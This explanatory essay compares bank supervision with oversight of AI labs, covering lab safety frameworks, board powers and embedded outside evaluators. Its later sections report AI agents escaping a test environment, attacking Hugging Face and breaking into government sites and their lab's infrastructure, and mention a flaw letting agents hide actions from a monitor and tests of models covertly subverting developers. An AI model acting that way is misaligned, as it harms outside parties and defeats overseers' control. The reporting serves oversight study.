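The biggest US banks have resident examiners, government supervisors who spend most of their time on one bank and often work in its offices. AI companies now use them as a model for outside evaluators. Resident examiners are more independent than Boeing's engineers, because the bank doesn't pay them, assign their work or decide whether to fire them. If those powers were all that mattered, examiners would have little reason to go easy on a bank.

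In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. His team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly Fed staff. Interviewees described colleagues who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Examiners depended on bankers for information and didn't want to lose their cooperation. The search for consensus within the Fed slowed decisions and weakened findings. Beim's report called some of this regulatory capture, which is when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to oversee.

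The interviews show that the people best placed to notice capture were seriously concerned about it, but not how many findings it affected. Looking back, staff may also have blamed deference for failures that came from not understanding the risks.

Carmen Segarra's case is more specific and more disputed. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded.

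The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, saying that it had dismissed her because of her performance and that it encouraged examiners to speak up. Its president, William Dudley, told senators that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer. This is a reasonable defence of a cooperative style, since an examiner whom bankers trust may learn of problems earlier. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the Fed guidance she relied on wasn't a law or regulation, so the whistleblower statute didn't protect her. The judge didn't decide whether her finding was correct.

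According to Segarra, the pressure came from her own superiors at the Fed, so Goldman didn't need any power over her job. An outside examiner also reports to managers, who may value good relations with the company more than one employee's finding. Even if her superiors were right about Goldman, an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether they were correcting a mistake or favoring the bank.

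### What carries over to AI labs

The findings about people's motives apply best to AI labs, because they don't depend on anything specific to banking or aviation. A safety evaluator can fear a board as much as an internal auditor does. A lab's managers can punish an evaluator through pay or a poor ranking, as Boeing's managers could. Evaluators also depend on the lab's researchers for access and explanations, as bank examiners depend on bankers. These pressures may be stronger at a lab, where the evidence of danger is often ambiguous and evaluators can more easily persuade themselves that a milder conclusion is fair.

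The Dodd-Frank results are a reason not to judge a lab by its organisation chart. A lab that sets up a risk committee because investors or lawmakers expect one may gain as little as the reluctant banks did. Asking how often the committee meets and whether any member could understand a test result is more informative. The selection problem also applies to labs. If those with a direct line to the board have fewer accidents, the reason may be that they were more careful from the start.

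The favourable results from banks are harder to apply to AI labs, because they depend on measures that labs lack. A bank's bad loans appear in its accounts, and its share price gives an imperfect daily estimate of its prospects. Researchers can use these figures to check whether a risk department made any difference, and directors can use them to check whether its warnings were sensible. Banks' risk measures aren't fully settled, and many failed badly in 2007. But a lab may test for years whether its models could help someone make biological weapons without ever learning whether its threshold was right. Its board is therefore less likely than a bank's to find out that the risk team has become too timid.

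The reforms at Boeing depended on a regulator. Boeing's engineers applied published safety rules, and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft or ground one already in service, as it did with the 737 MAX. Congress could change who oversaw those engineers because the government already had a role in their work. An AI evaluator mostly applies thresholds that the lab wrote and sends the results to people the lab employs. A direct line to the board lets that evaluator report to someone else in the company, but it doesn't provide an outside authority like the one Boeing's engineers could have called on.

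## Who do risk teams report to at the leading labs now?

An evaluator who disagrees with a lab's managers usually has to find someone inside the company who can overrule them. Some bodies can stop the chief executive, while others only give advice the chief executive can reject, and their names don't always make clear which they are. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the Safety and Security Committee can block a release.

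The table below covers six labs. The information for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026. The information for the other five comes mainly from Stelling and colleagues' descriptions of their 2025 safety frameworks, so some of it may be out of date. "Not stated" means that the answer isn't in these documents, though the company may have an internal rule that covers it.

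| Lab | Who heads the risk work | Who appoints that person | Who decides on training or release | Who can reverse the decision | Can staff reach the board without management? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Chief executive and the officer | Board | Only with a complaint about the officer |
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Not stated | Company leadership | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Not stated |
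| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Not stated | Senior executives | Not stated | Staff can report concerns anonymously; a route to the board is not stated |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whistleblowers have protection; a route to the board is not stated |

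A board can normally overrule its chief executive whether or not a safety framework mentions it, so the directors of Google's or Meta's parent company could still stop a release. But those labs haven't explained when the directors would hear about a dispute or what they would do about it.

None of these documents says who appoints the head of risk, so the published rules leave out one of the main protections for someone who reports an unwelcome finding.

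### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's policy makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and handles reports of violations.

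The same person therefore approves a release and interprets the rules it must satisfy, which mixes the first and second lines. When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held the post. Someone of that rank can argue with the chief executive as a near equal, but also helps run the research that the policy is supposed to limit.

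Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. Directors can therefore read what the staff objected to, but only after the executives have decided.

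Both have to approve the report, so in principle an officer who refuses can block it. The policy doesn't specify what happens after a refusal or require the board's consent to replace the officer. If the chief executive can appoint someone more agreeable, the officer's refusal does little to stop the report.

The timing of the reports leaves another gap. Suppose Anthropic publishes one on 1 March and the next on 1 September. In April it could release a much more capable model, as long as the officer approved and the company published an analysis of the new risks. The directors might not get another full report for almost five months. They would surely hear about a big release another way, but the policy wouldn't require their agreement.

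Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the lack of any gate before deployment the policy's most important omission. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require the board to sign off on models above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company noticeably more accountable.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, also gave the officer fewer fixed rules to enforce. Earlier versions listed the safeguards that each level of capability required, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't implement them. The new version turned many of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong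 argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors adopted weaker safeguards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the threat of a pause gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But the change makes the officer's job harder in a dispute, because instead of pointing to a missing safeguard that the policy required, the officer more often has to persuade the chief executive that an argument for going ahead isn't strong enough.

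### What Anthropic's board and trust can stop

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose Larkfield's new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells a model that gives just as much help. Larkfield could argue that releasing its model would make hardly any difference. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the risk officer couldn't accept that argument by themselves.

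A check makes sense here because every lab could make the same argument about every other lab. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could argue that the risk is low in absolute terms, and would then need only each other's approval.

The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, which makes it harder for managers to redefine a threshold. Anthropic made four revisions in the five months after the February rewrite, and three of them changed how it defines a dangerous capability. It publishes a list of the changes with short explanations, so outsiders can see whether a threshold moved just after a model reached it. Only the chief executive and the officer can propose changes under this procedure, so directors who wanted a stricter threshold would have to persuade them or use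 the board's general powers.

The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). They include Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026 (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may find it hard to judge a disputed test result on their own, but since April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy has let them ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and given them a say in who conducts it, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

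For most releases the trust can only advise. According to NDTV Profit, it can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board. If the trustees thought he was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade those directors to stop him, or replace them with people who would. That may work if a chief executive ignores safety for months, but it is much less useful when a release is only days away.

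The trust's appointees also did not make up a majority of the sitting directors in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum about the company's certificate of incorporation, the board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. Shareholders had elected the remaining directors, Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president) and Yasmin Razavi.

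If the six directors split three to three, the chief executive breaks the tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and Amodei and the other two had voted to release it, his tie-breaking vote would have released it. With the empty seat filled, he could have lost four to three. This is only an illustration, because directors don't have to vote with whoever appointed them. But the safer rule for Larkfield was that a tie leaves a safety limit in place. At Anthropic, the tie is broken by the person most likely to oppose the limit.

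The founders will also have a lot of power. NDTV Profit reports that the share structure in Anthropic's listing documents gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In early October, before Anthropic filed the documents, loops found no such power in the certificate then in force and concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public. The trust's power to act against the founders therefore depends on terms that outsiders had little chance to examine while the company grew.

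### Complaints that reach Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the people who can receive it. In the policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches from retaliation. The policy also bars non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

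The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company decided were unfounded, so managers can't keep a complaint from the directors just by rejecting it. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic has to tell the board promptly.

Employees have no similar route for a complaint about the chief executive. They can avoid the officer by going to another executive, but that executive probably works for the chief executive too.

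The procedure also covers only breaches. An evaluator who thinks that Anthropic has followed every step and still accepted far too much risk has no breach to report. The evaluator has to put the objection into the internal criticism of the Risk Report and hope that the directors take it seriously. At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, which makes it harder to soften a finding because many readers will know what the tests showed. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the decisions were right.

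### OpenAI's advisory group and its board committee

At OpenAI, staff record test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains, and recommends what to do. It only advises, since OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of OpenAI's board. It can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. These powers are worded broadly enough to cover a compute cap as well as a release.

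In October 2025 the committee's powers became part of a settlement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

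These conditions address two problems that a direct line to the board would not solve at Larkfield. If managers raise a threshold so that a bad result no longer counts, a committee with this power can still stop the release. And directors who may not consider shareholders' returns have no reason to count only the losses that the company itself would pay for. But the conditions specifically mention halting releases, so a committee that wanted to limit a training run would have to rely on its more general powers.

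The committee also has at least one member with deep technical expertise, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. He could question an evaluator's method in a way that most part-time directors probably couldn't. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wants the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, which is difficult for a committee that meets in private.

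The weak point is how a dispute gets from the advisory group to the committee. The clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote give the committee "visibility into processes", but don't require anyone to tell it when OpenAI's leaders reject the group's advice. They also don't give evaluators a way to contact it. OpenAI's framework mentions a policy for whistleblowers but doesn't promise to protect them from retaliation. If OpenAI copied the step in Larkfield's ladder that automatically sends every refusal upwards, these disputes would reach the committee, which can act on the group's advice.

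### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team used to be responsible for testing the company's models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks before the team was disbanded, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

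OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. It says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times, which hasn't withdrawn its story, had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled separate subjects. Their disagreement is mostly about whether these people still make up one team.

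Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. A model might be somewhat better at hacking and somewhat better at improving itself, and the combination could be more dangerous than either specialist's results suggest. By OpenAI's account, Jain can combine the results. But the bad news from all three areas then passes through one person, and OpenAI didn't say in its statement whom she reports to. If her staff also build the safeguards, she has to judge her own department's work.

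There is some evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can win an argument even when it costs the company money. Jain gave the public explanation when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after finding that AI agents were exceeding their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission.

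The researchers who raised concerns seem to have convinced management, so the case doesn't show what the Safety and Security Committee would do if management refused.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

As Stelling and colleagues describe them, none of the other four labs' frameworks clearly names a body with the power to stop a chief executive.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, so readers can't tell which ones advise and which decide. Meta's framework has a leadership team make decisions, and that team asks outside experts for advice where it considers them relevant.

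Microsoft is clearer about its management. It gives designated senior executives authority over risk, and employees can report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation. The company's independent internal audit also covers its framework, and can normally warn the directors but can't overrule a chief executive. Stelling and colleagues couldn't establish whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks or only check whether staff followed the procedure.

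xAI's framework allows the company to shut a system down temporarily if its risks are "material and unjustifiable", but it is vague about how anyone would decide this. On the other hand, it protects employees who tell government agencies about an imminent threat to public safety. An xAI evaluator might therefore find it easier to identify a permitted route to the government than one to the directors.

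Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the parent company's directors also oversee a search engine or a rocket business. Even a board committee that takes risk seriously may have little time for a disputed AI test and few members who could understand it.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues first published their assessment of 12 companies in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and weighted each one. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises the people responsible. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, which made 780 scores. They supported each score with quotations and reasons, so anyone who disagrees can check the quoted clause.

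Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores below are for governance at the six leading labs.

| Lab | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
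| Microsoft | 24% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Some of the overall governance scores are up to four points higher elsewhere in the same assessment, but the six labs rank in the same order.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly opposite strengths. OpenAI's framework gives a board committee real power, but includes no internal auditors to check that the reports the committee reads are complete. Anthropic had a risk officer and an outside trust but no board committee for risk. Its board now has one, but version 3.4 of the policy doesn't give that committee any specific job. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy before version 3, so the current policy could score higher or lower.

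These scores measure only published promises, so a lab with strict internal rules will score badly if it keeps them private, and a committee can score highly even if it rarely meets. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to use judgement to decide how well a clause met a criterion.

Some high scores may have been easy to earn. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 90% for a management committee on AI risk, and the South Korean internet company Naver got 90% for giving final decisions to its board or a risk committee. Neither is a leading developer. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish.

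Google DeepMind and xAI both updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and some of the changes weakened commitments or made them less specific. Because the companies didn't clearly explain these changes, outsiders can't tell whether they learned something or want more freedom. Anthropic also removed a major commitment when it dropped the implied pause, but it explained its reasons at length, so critics could at least dispute them.

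Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best clause any of the 12 had written for each criterion. It would score only 28% for analysing risk, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers of AI. For governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. It could combine existing arrangements such as Anthropic's risk officer and trust, OpenAI's board committee, G42's management committee and Microsoft's internal audit.

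## What do outside evaluators add when they work inside the lab?

A lab could adopt the best clause from every published framework and still have only its own employees test its models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let in embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab but for other organisations. These evaluators first came for a few days or weeks at a time, and from the autumn they came under announced programmes.

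At Larkfield, an outside employer would protect an evaluator from the head of research better than a direct line to the board could, because the head of research couldn't cut the evaluator's bonus, give them duller work or put them first in line for a layoff. But Larkfield would still decide which models and records the evaluator could see, and whether to invite them back. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

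Of the seven ways managers can get around a finding, having an outside employer mainly protects against firing the evaluator. If the evaluator can publish freely, it's also harder for managers to soften the finding. Managers can still narrow the test, cut the time allowed or withhold access, and they can write these limits into an outsider's contract. Written limits are easier to spot than unwritten ones, provided the evaluator is allowed to disclose them.

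Some evaluators depend less on labs for money than others. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so it could survive financially if a lab shut it out. But it would find it much harder to study unreleased models without any lab's cooperation. Clubic reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also doubt METR's independence because it comes from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic. Evaluators who share a lab's outlook may overlook the same problems the lab does, even if it doesn't pay them.

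### What managers, directors and the public can do with a finding

Outside evaluators working inside a lab can report faults to its managers, who can fix them soonest. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents by attacking it. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

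That arrangement works for security holes, because managers want to fix them and publishing the details could help attackers, but it works much less well for findings that would delay a release, because the managers who receive them may prefer not to act.

Directors can overrule those managers, but no embedded evaluator is publicly known to have a formal line to a lab's board. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover access and publication, but include no stated right to bring a finding to the directors or meet them without executives. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report. That right belongs to the trustees, so an evaluator who had found something alarming couldn't use it to get a hearing.

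Directors already have access to confidential information, so the labs' main objection to wider publication, that it could expose trade secrets, is a poor reason to keep findings from them. Larkfield could send every outside report to its risk committee, unredacted, on the day managers receive it, and let the evaluators ask for a meeting. This would take little effort and would give the committee a check on what its own risk leader reports.

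Members of the public can stop buying a lab's products or shares, and lawmakers can call its executives to testify, though the public can't order a lab to stop a training run. The prospect of a critical report may also persuade managers to fix a problem before the report comes out. However, the public and lawmakers see the least evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement about whatever the lab has removed from the report.

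### METR's six days at OpenAI

Labs used to keep tighter control over what evaluators published. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication, according to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026).

After the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The 91-page report was the most comprehensive account of the incident so far, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

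OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and could cover only the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking into systems for two months. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

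OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. To read them all in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read more than 55 a day. They gave much of the reading to AI models instead. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said these models were very credulous and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague on the investigation, said the team's view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they learned how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would probably have published a seriously incomplete account.

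Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the outside evaluators may have missed the most important part. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he considers more relevant to how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth. OpenAI says it supported publishing the outside report and that the collaboration set an important precedent.

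OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily, and that gave it some influence over what they wrote. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

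An evaluator who wants to return to the lab has a reason to be tactful. This is close to the hidden favour in Tirole's model, except that nobody has to offer a bargain. METR and Redwood deserve credit for admitting this incentive, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and the processes that train them. Amodei argued that such evaluators are needed because outsiders cannot otherwise verify promises to slow down.

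Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also seemed to promise evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

The evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. Experts worry about a conflict of interest because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator who offends one lab can lose work there and may seem risky to the other.

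In late September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The one-page accord made independent evaluation one of four safety measures but didn't specify how it should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* points out that it contains no means of enforcement. So the labs and the evaluators had to negotiate the details themselves.

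Two people familiar with those talks told Reuters that both labs were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

The labs' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR evaluates several competing companies, so its staff could carry one lab's methods to another without meaning to. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would reduce the risk of leaks without affecting what an evaluator can publish. Having evaluators watched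 would make it awkward for an employee to tell them anything in confidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to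 mean that it thought he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies doing so, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three researchers say in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described. They declined to explain further because the company generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

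Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. An employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still give them information they aren't entitled to, but OpenAI has not publicly given an example of what the three shared. The researchers addressed their letter to members of the board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others, but management gave the public reply.

The dismissals matter for outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right, because evaluators learn a great deal from employees who tell them where to look. Employees who saw three colleagues dismissed without learning exactly why may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible. A written list of what employees may share would help, and two weeks later Anthropic announced something similar.

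### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's terms of 15 October tell employees to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Of these exceptions, architecture is the most likely to hinder an evaluator. An evaluator checking whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning may need to know how the model does that reasoning. Anthropic withholds these details because its evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they matter enough. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team also cannot share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

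Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | None announced |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Same as the second tier | METR |

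METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, if METR finds that a model evades its monitor under certain conditions and Anthropic deletes those conditions, METR can still warn readers that the missing passage is important. This gives Anthropic a reason not to delete too much, since excessive cuts could bring public criticism from an organisation it chose itself.

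New evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards, according to Reuters. This probation makes sense for security, but evaluators have to please the company before they gain the freedom to criticise it.

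Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, on simulated attacks, alignment tests and checks of safeguards. Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of this work. The two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Gomez and colleagues' warning about outside auditors who hope to sell a company other services applies here. Anthropic says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations, which would remove the conflict of interest.

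### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Only approved employees; agreed models and periods |
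| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards | Not stated | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
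| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons |

Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well still help OpenAI's researchers fix a model, but an assessor that reports mainly to the people who train the model gives everyone else little oversight of them.

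Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If models can hide their reasoning, the fact that nobody has caught one misbehaving is weak evidence for the third claim.

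OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern without their managers finding out therefore can't safely take it to Apollo. METR, by contrast, had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff.

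Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap, but otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule protects against errors, since employees can misremember or repeat rumours. But it also gives the company a say over the evidence that managers most want to control, such as an account of what someone said in a meeting. Larkfield could still protect against rumours by letting evaluators publish unconfirmed accounts, labelled as such, alongside the company's denial.

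Critics think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. During his last week at OpenAI, Balesni watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to after Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

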